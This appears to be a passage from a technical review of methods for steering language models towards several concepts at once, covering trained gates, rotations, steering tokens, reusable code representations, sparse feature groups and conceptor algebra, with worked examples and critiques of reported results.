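The direction can differ from one hidden state to the next because the network is non-linear. If the score were max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₂ − 2), the state (1, 1) would move along (1, 0), while (1, 3) would move along (1, 1). The same network works for any combination of the labels it was trained on, but adding a label requires retraining. Oozeer and colleagues still have to tune the strength α for each combination, by searching for the largest value at which a language model rates the text as coherent.

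Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a separate classifier that reads the model's last layer. For conversational tones in OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised the average probability of the target labels by 0.37 with one tone, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three. It usually did better than adding difference-in-means vectors, but with three labels neither method had much effect. They also took the combinations where the classifier's scores most favoured K-Steering and asked a language model to judge the generated text. The judge preferred K-Steering in 10 of the 15 cases, but in only two of the five with three labels.

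K-Steering's low score in the comparison with gates, 43.2, may be a poor measure of the non-linear method. According to that study's appendix, its version of K-Steering used a linear classifier. The gradient of a linear score is the same for every hidden state, so the edit would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the angles between concept vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly oppose each other (cosine −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" partly align (0.46). Some concept vectors are also much longer than others. Instead of adding the vectors, ORBIT applies one rotation inside a subspace that contains all the target concepts.

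For each token, ORBIT measures how far the hidden state lies along each concept direction. Concepts with positive values need no correction. ORBIT weights each concept with a negative value by the size of that value, and the weighted sum of the concept directions is the target. ORBIT then rotates the part of the hidden state inside the subspace towards the target, without changing that part's length.

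Suppose the two concepts lie along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (−3, −4, 2). The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of the hidden state inside the subspace, (−3, −4, 0), has length 5, so pointing it in the target direction gives (3, 4, 0). The third number stays at 2 because it lies outside the subspace, and the result is (3, 4, 2). The hidden state keeps its original length, so ORBIT can edit every layer without making the state longer.

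The rotation can be too weak when only a small part of the hidden state lies in the subspace. ORBIT then adds a push, whose strength must again be searched for separately for each combination. The combinations are otherwise all held out.

When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards two personality traits at once, such as humour and empathy, the average rating rose from 1.76 out of 10 without steering to 4.03 with ORBIT and 2.50 with vector addition. With three conversational tones, it rose only from 5.22 to 5.79 with ORBIT and 5.49 with vector addition. These main comparisons don't include prompting. When Gurgurov and colleagues tested combinations of language and behaviour, ORBIT did no better than constant steering strengths, so its advantage on traits and tones may not extend to language.

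### Training the vectors to stay apart

MAT-Steer (Nguyen et al., 2025) trains both the concept vectors and the gates that set their strengths at each token. Its objective penalises overlap between the vectors and favours edits that act on few tokens. This is meant to remove interference during training so that it doesn't have to be corrected later.

This requires knowing all the concepts in advance. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding one behaviour means recomputing every vector, since the new one must be orthogonal to all the old ones. The method may also be hard to transfer. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to reproduce it and found that the second concept often had little visible effect. They add that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general, and that it may only reflect the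 difficulty of balancing several training goals. The evidence from the gates also suggests that making vectors orthogonal would solve only part of the problem.

### A trained word for "and"

Radevski and colleagues steer the model through its input. They train a new token's vector for each behaviour and place the tokens after the user's question. They keep the model's weights fixed and don't directly edit its hidden states during a run. The tokens influence the response through attention, as ordinary words would.

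Each token is trained to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. The model first answers a prompt that includes an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish". Training then replaces the instruction with the token and adjusts the token until the model assigns nearly the same probabilities to that answer. The researchers used ten wordings per instruction and sampled 50,000 prompts per behaviour, far more than the 60 examples for a gate. But each vector corresponds to a readable instruction, which is closer to an explicit definition than a set of contrasting texts is.

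They then train one more token for combining behaviours. The teacher receives two instructions, and the student receives the first behaviour's token, the combining token and the second behaviour's token. Only the combining token changes during this stage. A penalty keeps its vector at right angles to the behaviour tokens so that it doesn't stand for one of them.

The 15 behaviours covered language, number of words, number of sentences and use of capitals. A program can check all of them, so scoring doesn't rely on a language model. The researchers kept German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences out of the combining token's training, though each of these four behaviours had its own trained token. For example, the combining token was trained on "Spanish in 10 to 50 words", but "German in 10 to 50 words" was held out. All combinations of three behaviours were also new, because the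 combining token was trained only on pairs.

The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's responses that met every requirement. The last two columns cover combinations that include at least one of the four behaviours left out of the combining token's training.

| Method | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Held-out triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour tokens with nothing between them | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
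| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Behaviour tokens with the trained combining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained tokens plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The held-out pairs are harder than the trained ones. German, for instance, has its own capitalisation rules, which conflict with title case. Performance with written instructions drops even more between the two sets, although no pair was held out for them, so the combining token's drop is not good evidence of a failure to generalise. The combining token also keeps its advantage over both simpler ways of joining the behaviour tokens on the held-out pairs, which is better evidence that it does generalise.

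This is the clearest evidence so far that a trained operation can work on combinations it wasn't trained on. Using a combining token also scales better than joint gates. Ten concepts need ten behaviour tokens and one combining token, whereas joint gates need 45 training runs for the pairs alone. In Qwen3-14B, adding triples to the training data lowered accuracy on held-out triples from 68.0% to 63.9%. Radevski and colleagues take this as a sign that pairs were enough to learn a general operation, though overfitting to the training triples could also explain it.

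The operation depends on the order of the tokens, so it is not quite a logical "and". With three behaviours in Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the best and worst order of the same tokens. Written instructions were also sensitive to order, but less so. With four behaviours, the tokens alone became unstable even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

The tokens' advantage over instructions also depends on the model. On held-out triples, tokens clearly beat instructions in both Qwen models of the cross-model comparison and in SmolLM3-3B, did about equally well in the smaller Llama, and did slightly worse in the larger Llama, OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. Combining tokens with written instructions was more dependable, beating instructions alone on held-out pairs and triples in all seven models. In the larger Llama, adding tokens to the instructions raised accuracy on triples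 from 40.2% to 52.9%. As with the gates, the instructions included no worked examples, so these comparisons don't show how well a prompt with examples would do.

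## Concepts that models already store as separate parts

Gates and combining tokens are extra components that must be trained. They might be unnecessary if the model already stores some concepts as separate parts, because an edit could then replace one part without changing the others. Programming is a good place to look for such parts because the same function can be written in Java or Haskell, with a loop or with recursion, and running the program shows whether an edit worked.

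### A state that is a sum of parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes the Factored World Hypothesis, which is that transformers tend to store independent aspects of their input in orthogonal subspaces, even when one joint representation would be more accurate. Storing them separately takes far fewer dimensions. For example, with 31 functions, ten programming languages and two strategies, a model would need 620 directions to give every combination its own, but only 43 to give each function, language and strategy its own.

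In October 2026, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested a version of this idea on models that write code. They assume that after reading a programming task, a model holds a state Z that is roughly a sum:

Z ≈ Z₀ + F(function) + L(language) + S(strategy)

Z₀ is what all tasks have in common, and the strategy is either a loop or recursion. The important claim is that each part depends only on its own variable, so "sum the digits" adds the same F in Java as in Rust. This can hold even if the parts aren't at right angles.

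### Finding the state to edit

To test the formula, Christensen and colleagues first had to find where in the model they could edit Z. They wrote prompts that began with a description of the task and ended with the same formatting instruction. Once the model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the description and let it write the program. The model could then write a correct program only by using information that had already reached the positions of the closing instruction.

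A transformer holds this information as keys and values, which each attention layer computes from the hidden state at every position. When the model generates a new token, the keys determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and the values are the information that position contributes. In these experiments, Z is the set of keys and values at the closing instruction.

The researchers screened 26 instruction-tuned models on 31 tasks in ten languages, and counted a program as correct only if it passed six tests. The strongest coding models kept a substantial part of their ability without the description. Versions of the models without instruction tuning lost much more.

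The editing experiments used the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They also included RWKV-7, a recurrent model that keeps all its information about earlier text in one fixed-size state. Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code, served as a control.

### From a sum of digits to a product

Suppose the model is about to write a Haskell function that sums the digits of a number, and the edit should make it multiply them instead. The edit comes from prompts in other languages. In Java, for instance, the formula gives

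Z(product, Java) − Z(sum, Java) ≈ F(product) − F(sum)

because Z₀, the Java part and the strategy part appear in both states and cancel. Christensen and colleagues compute this difference for each of the other languages and average the results. It is a difference in means again, but it covers the keys and values at every chosen layer and position, so it is a much larger object than one concept vector.

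Two numbers are enough to show the calculation:

| Language | State for the sum | State for the product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | (4, 3) | (1, 5) | (−3, 2) |
| Rust | (6, 0) | (4, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Average | | | (−2.5, 2) |

If the Haskell state for the sum is (5, 7), the edited state is (2.5, 9). If the formula held exactly, the Java and Rust differences would be identical, and (2.5, 9) would be the state the model reaches when someone asks for the product in Haskell. The practical test is whether the model now writes a correct Haskell program for the product.

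### Transport, installation and composition

The Haskell example is what Christensen and colleagues call transport, which replaces one function with another and keeps the language. In installation, the prompt names a language but no function, and the edit has to supply the function. Composition is the hardest of the three. The prompt asks for a function without saying which one or in what language, and two edits supply the missing parts:

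Z′ = Z(neither named) + Δ(product) + Δ(Haskell)

Each Δ is the mean state with that part specified minus the mean state with it left open. The digit-product edit comes from prompts in languages other than Haskell, and the Haskell edit comes from prompts for functions other than the digit product, so the combination of the two is strictly held out.

All three tests largely succeeded in the selected models. Edits estimated in other languages generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the target language, and composing function and language still worked well. The same procedure showed no sign of reusable parts in Pythia. Adding a third edit for the strategy made success much less common, even in the models that composed function and language well.

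These results come from only four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the number of even digits. All four go through the digits and combine them, so a function edit mostly has to change one step. Christensen and colleagues picked functions that the models could already write without access to the description. They left out Python as a target because the models write it by default, so most tests consist of 36 programs. Even if the programs were independent, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by 15 points.

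The prompts used to create the edits also had exactly the same wording as the prompts the edits were applied to. Christensen and colleagues think this probably raised the success rates. When they varied the wording, most edits still worked, but noticeably less often. Averaging over several wordings seemed to help.

The models were also chosen because the method works on them. The same edits mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. When this model still had access to the description, the edits were too weak to override it, and without the description, the model wrote much worse programs. Mistral may store function and language separately elsewhere, but someone would have to find where before using them.

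### What the parts contain

Christensen and colleagues tested whether a state that supports correct programs contains a copy of what the model has read. They showed models an example program and asked them to write the same function in the same language. When it had access to the example, Gemma-4-31B copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. When access was blocked, it never produced an identical program, but 31 of the 40 programs were still correct, so the state at the closing instruction was not a copy. RWKV-7 was an exception, reproducing the program exactly in 35 of 40 cases after receiving a state from a prompt with the example.

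States from a single example also carried over to other languages. Christensen and colleagues took the state that a model had formed from one program and inserted it into a prompt that requested another language. When the model could use the example without rereading it, this gave a correct program 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while random edits never gave one.

Averaging sometimes removed part of the function. One invented function adds 1 to every digit before summing them. States from single examples made Gemma-4-31B write it correctly in 42 of 50 cases, but the average of those states made the model write a plain digit sum in all ten languages, even though every example contained the extra step. Perhaps this model stores an unfamiliar step differently for each language, so averaging partly cancels it out. In the other three models, the average for this function worked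 in at least nine of the ten languages.

Strategy is less independent of language than the formula assumes. Haskell programmers express repetition differently from Java programmers. In one test, an edit for "use iteration" taken from a Haskell program made Gemma-4-31B write a recursive Java function. When asked in words to use iteration, the same model wrote an ordinary loop. Christensen and colleagues therefore add a correction to the formula that depends on strategy and language together. Such a correction probably also makes the three-part combination harder, since averaging over other languages removes the piece needed for the target language.

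A more demanding experiment treats part of a function as reusable. The difference between "sum of the squared digits" and "sum of the digits" should amount to "square each digit first", and adding it to the state for "product of the digits" should give the product of the squared digits. For the number 253, that would change the answer from 30 to 900. Christensen and colleagues tried four such modifiers, and estimated each edit without using the function, language or wording of the prompt it was for. Out of 160 tests per model, the number of correct programs was

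- 111 for RWKV-7,
- 88 for Qwen3.6-27B,
- 71 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B,
- 48 for Gemma-4-31B.

Edits in random directions and edits for the wrong modifier never produced the target function. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 visibly contained the modifier in some incorrect form. The success rates of 30% to 69% are probably better estimates of how far the parts carry over than the main results, because the wording was new as well. They are much better than chance but too low to rely on. In a related test on Gemma-4-31B, a squaring edit from a single pair of prompts worked only at intermediate strengths.

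The amount a state can hold also seems to be limited. Christensen and colleagues added up to ten further instructions to a digit-sum task, such as using particular variable names. The more instructions they added, the longer the closing text had to be for the state to support a program that followed them. Instructions that had little effect on the computation were less likely to be in the state, and the model relied on rereading them. Editing the state would miss such concepts.

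### Why a model might store parts separately

Christensen and colleagues suggest that models learn reusable parts because their training data repeats the same computation in many languages. To test whether such data is enough to produce these parts, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence combined one of three "functions", which set the pattern of symbols, with one of eight "languages", which set how often those symbols appeared in a special form and which tokens were used for it. For example, one function usually produced two numbers followed by their sum modulo 3. Storing the functions once for all languages would take about 20 dimensions, compared with about 200 for storing them separately for each language.

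Two transformers learned to predict the next token almost as well as possible, but they differed sharply on the composition test. The one that could attend only to the current token and the seven before it had a success rate of 0.99, while the one that could attend to the whole sequence had a rate of 0.09.

A short attention window forces a model to pass information along, because the description soon moves out of reach. The second model could attend to the description at any point, and it apparently kept very little information anywhere else. When the researchers blocked its access to the description, it scored only 0.08, even with the correct description in its prompt. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has a reusable state that an edit can reach. The failure doesn't show that the second model had no separate parts. The attention window also may not be the only cause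 of the difference, because the first model had eight layers and the second had four.

The result fits a pattern in the screen of 26 models, where those that did well without the description tended to combine ordinary attention with short-window or recurrent layers. But those models were also newer and more capable, and Christensen and colleagues say the artificial data doesn't establish why large models have these parts.

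### Countries and relations as groups of features

Parts can also appear among the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that become active together. They worked mainly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and questions such as "What is the capital of China?", which combine a concept (China) with a relation (capital city).

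For each prompt, they collected the five most active features at every token and layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, because these are usually too general to interpret. The features that remained connected formed groups, and usually only two or three groups per prompt had much effect on the answer.

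Deng and colleagues changed the answer by setting one group's features to zero and strengthening another's. Replacing the China group with the Nigeria group turned "Beijing" into "Abuja". Replacing the capital group with the language group gave "Chinese", and replacing both gave "English", Nigeria's official language. The table shows the percentage of such edits that produced the intended answer. The last row is the product of the first two, which is the rate expected if the two changes succeeded independently.

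| Change | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 96 | 75 | 48 |
| Relation only | 93 | 98 | 23 |
| Both | 90 | 64 | 19 |
| Both, if independent | 89 | 74 | 11 |

For countries, the combined edits succeeded almost exactly as often as expected from the single edits. Most work on steering vectors doesn't test for this kind of predictability. For translation, the combined edits did worse than expected. The average for verbs means little, because the combined edits succeeded 79% of the time when the target was a word's first letter and never when it was an antonym or the past tense. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, concentrated on countries, which turned out to be the most favourable case.

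Deng and colleagues suggest that some relations, such as "antonym", fail because no fixed set of features can promote the right answer. A group of features for "capital city" can work by making city names more likely, but almost any word can be an antonym of something. The model may handle relations like this in its attention heads instead.

The combinations were not held out, unlike those in the programming experiments. Deng and colleagues defined the Nigeria group as the features common to prompts about Nigeria's capital, currency and language, and built the currency group from prompts about all ten countries. A prompt about Nigeria's currency had therefore contributed to both groups before the researchers tested them together, and only the wording of the test questions was new.

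The groups seem more useful than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature of each concept and relation, success on country facts fell from 96% to 83% for concepts, from 93% to 83% for relations, and from 90% to 75% for both together. The side effects of removing groups varied widely. With the groups for one country fact removed, the model still answered the other country questions perfectly and got 93% of the translations right. Removing the verb groups lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

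Most country groups began in the first layer, while relation groups were concentrated in the last quarter to half of the network. If other concepts are also spread over different layers, that might be one reason steering several concepts at once from a single layer often works poorly.

Finding the groups still took manual work. Automatic labels couldn't identify them, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain. For country facts, the researchers chose groups by removing them and checking how the answers changed. For the other tasks, they had to merge several groups. The groups therefore have a tested effect but no written definition. The tests cover one-word answers about ten countries, 11 nouns and adjectives or similar words, and eight verbs.

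### Hierarchies in the geometry

Christensen and colleagues also examined hidden states without editing them. In the middle layers of the models they selected, differences between functions accounted for more of the variation than differences between languages. Pythia showed signs of the same pattern, although language always accounted for more of the variation than function, and the edits failed. A pattern in the hidden states is therefore weaker evidence than a successful edit, and research on hierarchies of concepts relies largely on such patterns.

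After their work on yes-or-no concepts, Park and colleagues extended their theory to categories such as "animal" and "bird". According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), the extended theory represents categories as regions of the space, and the step from a broad category to a narrower one is at right angles to the broad one. For example, if "animal" is (4, 0) and "bird" is (4, 3), the step between them is (0, 3), which is at right angles to (4, 0). Adding this step to a hidden state would make it more about birds without making it less about animals.

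Xiong objects that this theory defines a category by its members and doesn't record what makes something a bird. His alternative comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by both its members and the attributes they share. Each attribute is a direction d with a threshold τ, and an object v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

A concept is then the region where all its attributes hold. Suppose "can fly" has the direction (1, 0), "hunts" has the direction (0, 1), and both thresholds are 1. A dove at (3, 0) only flies, a wolf at (0, 3) only hunts, and an eagle at (3, 2) does both, so it lies in the region for "bird of prey". Combining two concepts with "and" requires the attributes of both. The opposite operation finds the most specific concept that covers both, such as "predator" for dogs and wolves.

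This is closer to an explicit definition than anything in the programming or country experiments, because a reader can check a list of attributes. Xiong tested it on five areas of WordNet, a database that records facts such as "an eagle is a bird". In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions and thresholds predicted which objects had which attributes with F1 scores of 71.5 to 82.5. Random directions scored 45 to 50, and a perfect score is 100. Comparing the attributes of two concepts also predicted which was a kind of the other, with scores of 68 to 77. GPT-4o wrote the attributes and labeled which objects had them, so the first set of scores partly measures agreement between two language models.

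The evidence for the logical operations is weaker. Xiong reports that they rank the correct WordNet concepts higher than simple averaging does. But the top results for "horse and zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", even though a pony is not a zebra. The scoring formula also seems to conflict with the definition. For "and", it takes the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute. If "bird" scores 0.9 for flying and 0.1 for hunting, and "predator" scores 0.1 for flying and 0.9 for hunting, the combination scores 0.1 on both, although a bird of prey should score highly on both.

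The main experiments don't test edits. Xiong also chooses each attribute's direction to separate objects with the attribute from objects without it, and directions of that kind steered badly in AxBench. A direct test would add the "hunts" direction to the hidden state for "dove" and ask the model what the bird eats, whether it still flies, and whether it is a bird of prey.

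## Concepts as subspaces with AND, OR and NOT

Xiong's operations combine concepts without editing any hidden states. Conceptors, an older construction, can both combine concepts and edit hidden states. A conceptor is a matrix that lets some directions of a hidden state through and damps the rest. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, developed them for recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every step. Simple formulas for AND, OR and NOT turn conceptors into new conceptors, so combinations can be combined again, as the second of the four tests requires. It is less clear that the AND of two conceptors matches what a user means by "and".

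### From hidden states to a filter

A conceptor is computed from hidden states x, taken from texts that show the concept. The matrix R is the average of xxᵀ over these states. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the hidden state's components, and its other entries are the mean products of each pair of components. For example, the states (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3) give diagonal entries of 9 and 1/9, and off-diagonal entries of zero because the products 1 and −1 cancel.

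The conceptor C is the matrix that minimises

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

The first term penalises changes to the concept's own states. The second penalises letting anything through, since ‖C‖² is the sum of C's squared entries. The number α, called the aperture, sets the balance between them. The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every hidden state unchanged.

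R has a set of principal directions, all at right angles, that can be treated one at a time. If the states have a mean square of σ along one of them, and C multiplies that direction by s, the cost is σ(1 − s)² + α⁻²s². The cheapest choice is

s = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

This weight can't be negative, and it stays below 1 because the denominator is always larger than the numerator. With an aperture of 1, the weights in the example are 9/10 = 0.9 and (1/9)/(10/9) = 0.1, so C turns the hidden state (2, 1) into (1.8, 0.1). An aperture of 10 would raise the weights to 0.999 and 0.92, so C would barely change the hidden state. An aperture of 0.1 would lower them to 0.08 and 0.001.

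The conceptor's quota is the average of the weights, and it measures how much of the space the concept takes up. In the example, the quota is 0.5 at an aperture of 1.

There are two common ways to steer with a conceptor. Replacement uses h′ = βCh, where the strength β can be greater than 1. Interpolation mixes the filtered state with the original:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

### The three operations and their laws

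The formulas for combining conceptors A and B are

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

The last one is De Morgan's law, by which "A or B" means "not neither". Let A be the conceptor from the example, and let B come from the states (3, 2) and (3, −2), whose mean squares are 9 and 4. Both have the same principal directions, so the formulas apply to each weight separately:

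| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| NOT A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A AND B | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A OR B | 0.95 | 0.80 |

For the first direction, AND gives 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1) = 0.82. Roughly, AND keeps directions that both conceptors keep, and OR keeps directions that either keeps.

Jaeger derives these formulas from operations on the data. OR adds the two R matrices, as if the two sets of states had been merged. In the first direction, this gives a mean square of 18 and a weight of 18/19, or about 0.95. NOT inverts the mean squares, so 9 becomes 1/9. AND then follows from De Morgan's law.

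Several laws of Boolean logic carry over exactly. Double negation cancels, and the order and grouping of ANDs make no difference. But combining a conceptor with itself changes it, even though "Spanish and Spanish" should mean "Spanish". For example, 0.9 AND 0.9 is 0.82, and combining nine copies lowers the weight to 0.5. Each repetition has the same effect as narrowing the aperture. Similarly, a weight of 0.5 combined with its own negation gives 0.33, even though "Spanish and not Spanish" should leave nothing.

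*Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (Strock, Rougier and Hinaut, 2020) proposes a version of AND that averages A⁻¹ and B⁻¹. Then 0.9 AND 0.9 is 0.9, as it should be, but the result now depends on the grouping. With weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, combining the first two before the third gives 0.18, and combining the last two first gives 0.30.

Conceptors with weights of exactly 0 or 1 avoid the problem of repetition, but they still break the distributive law. For example, "concise, and in Spanish or French" should mean the same as "concise and in Spanish, or concise and in French". But if each of the three concepts keeps a single line, and the three lines lie in one plane, then "Spanish or French" keeps the whole plane, so the first version gives the line for "concise". The second version gives nothing, because "concise" shares no direction with either language.

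The algebra defines a relation between broader and narrower concepts, which concept vectors lack. Jaeger calls a conceptor B more abstract than A if combining A with some conceptor by OR gives B. In the table, B is more abstract than A because none of B's weights is smaller than the corresponding weight in A. One would have to measure whether a language model's conceptor for "animal" is more abstract in this sense than its conceptor for "bird".

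### The first use in language models

Postmus and Abreu (2024) applied conceptors to language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They tested two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, on functions such as giving a word's antonym or translating it. They computed each conceptor from examples of one function, and it generally steered the models better than an added vector did.

They also tested tasks that required two functions at once. Combining the two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging the two functions' vectors, but averaging is a weak baseline because it halves each vector.

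It is slightly puzzling that AND succeeded, because it should damp whatever belongs to only one of the functions. It may have worked because the conceptors were broad. If one conceptor gives a direction a weight of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.9, AND gives it 0.89, so the direction is barely damped.

### Steering with both ends of a concept

The most detailed study so far is *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026). It covers sentiment, political leaning and depression, each of which has two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment. For each concept, the researchers built one conceptor from all 200 sentences in 100 contrasting pairs. They examined the subspaces in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-3B and two versions of Gemma 2) and steered the two Gemma models.

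They propose the quota as a fast way to choose a layer. Computing it for every layer took under 30 seconds, and in most tests it correlated strongly (up to 0.96) with how well a trained classifier could detect the concept at that layer. It failed on a set of clinical depression posts in two of the models, probably because the classifier did little better than chance at any layer. However, the quota may not show which layer is best for steering, because it predicts detection and AxBench found that good detectors can steer badly.

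The quota is also a limited measure of the concepts, because it mostly reflects the number of sentences. At an aperture of 10, the weights in the smaller Gemma added up to 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret this order as rising complexity, but the conceptors pass nearly every direction in which the sentences differ, including topic and wording. The spread was wider in Qwen, from 188.7 to 193.8.

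To score the steering, classifiers compared each edited response with the model's normal response. The win ratio is the share of prompts for which the edited response scored higher. On 500 new prompts, the results were:

| Method | Sentiment, 2B | Politics, 2B | Depression, 2B | Sentiment, 9B | Politics, 9B | Depression, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
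| Adding the concept's mean state | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Adding the concept's mean minus that of random sentences | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

An edit with no effect should score about 0.5, so only sentiment responded strongly. The two added vectors are also unusual because both average over the two poles, which removes the difference between positive and negative that an ordinary steering vector is built to capture.

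Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if its responses were on average more than twice as long as normal, usually because the model kept repeating itself. This happened in 13% of settings that applied conceptors by interpolation, against 58% of those that added the mean state and 30% of those that used the vector that subtracts random sentences. Conceptor replacement, which had a higher median win ratio than interpolation, was degenerate in 38% of settings. These rates also depend on the range of strengths tried. Interpolation used strengths of 0.4 to 0.8, while the additive methods went up to five times the full vector. The results are fair evidence that interpolation is hard to misuse, but they don't show how often a well-chosen vector would ruin the text.

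### Why a filter doesn't choose a side

A user normally wants either positive or negative text, but a conceptor trained on both can't steer toward just one. R contains squares and products, so states at 3 and −3 along some direction both contribute 9. If the resulting weight is 0.9, a state at 2 moves to 1.8 and a state at −2 moves to −1.8. The filter can make sentiment more prominent relative to everything it damps, but it doesn't change which side of zero a state is on.

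The political results fit this account. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the conceptor raised the smaller Gemma's share of left-leaning answers from 70% to 84%. Neutral answers disappeared, and right-leaning answers became rarer. When the prompt began with "You are a republican", the conceptor raised left-leaning answers from 50.3% to 54.0% and right-leaning ones from 44.0% to 46.0%. In both cases the edit made the model take a side, and the model and the prompt largely determined which side.

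Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to amplify the concept without favouring a pole. They call the sentiment conceptor balanced, although its win ratio was 0.76 on positive prompts and 0.48, about chance, on negative ones. Ordinary difference-in-means vectors scored 0.64 on positive prompts when pointed towards positive text, and 0.72 on negative prompts when pointed towards negative text. Someone who knew which pole they wanted could therefore have averaged 0.68 by choosing the right vector, compared with 0.62 for the conceptor.

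They also argue that a conceptor can achieve anything an added vector can because, for sentiment in the Gemma models, the subspace of both poles contains at least 95% of the difference between the poles' means. This doesn't follow, because a conceptor that keeps a direction leaves a state roughly where it was along that direction, whereas adding a vector moves it.

Training a conceptor on one pole alone, as Postmus and Abreu did for their functions, can favour that pole if it uses directions the other doesn't. In these models the two poles' subspaces overlap by about 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they do differ somewhat. But if the activations for positive and negative texts differed only in sign, their separate conceptors would be identical.

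Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, go further and subtract the unwanted pole:

C = C(success) AND NOT C(failure)

They steered robots using hidden states from successful and failed attempts at a task, and report that average success rates rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on real robots. This is good evidence that a conceptor can push towards a desired outcome, at least where success and failure vary along different directions. It would not help where they differ in sign along the same direction. If both have a weight of 0.9 along that direction, 0.9 AND NOT 0.9 is about 0.10, so the edit damps the direction that separates them.

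Adding a constant vector to the filtered state would avoid this limit, because a constant can move a state from one side to the other. According to Miao and colleagues, Postmus and Abreu did this in 2025 with affine edits based on conceptors. These edits did better than purely additive methods, and combining them with Boolean operations did better than combining vectors.

### Testing AND and AND NOT

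Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the Boolean operations only in the smaller Gemma. They chose two pairs of concepts based on how much their subspaces overlap, measured as the average squared cosine of the angles between the ten strongest directions of each. The overlap is 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and 0.50 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights. The difference was slightly smaller at layer 15, where they compared the two pairs directly and the overlaps were 0.28 and 0.53. Even an overlap of 0.19 is well above chance, since two random sets of ten directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions would have an overlap below 0.01.

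The test had 300 questions per pair of concepts, such as what the government's top priority should be. Each question had one answer that reflected both concepts, two that each reflected only one, and one that was neutral. The table shows the average probability of the answer each operation was meant to favour, with each method at its best setting.

| Operation | Intended answer | Unedited | Edited |
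|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The last row shows the clearest success. The probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone also fell, from 0.31 to 0.22, so the edit promoted one concept and suppressed a related one. For sentiment without politics, the politics-only answer barely changed in probability, and the added probability came mainly from the neutral answer.

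Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND needs overlapping concepts. The probabilities don't show this, since AND raised the probability of the "both" answer by 0.06 for the distant pair and 0.05 for the close one. However, the model didn't choose that answer more often for the distant pair. Such small gains might also come partly from picking the best setting or from a general shift away from neutral answers.

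A conceptor built from 200 sentences gives zero weight to most of the model's directions, so its matrix has no inverse and the usual formula for AND, which needs one, doesn't apply. Jaeger's general definition covers this case by keeping only directions that lie exactly in both subspaces. In a space this large, two sets of 200 unrelated hidden states would normally share no such direction, and AND would give zero. The measured effects of AND therefore depend on how the software approximates the missing inverses.

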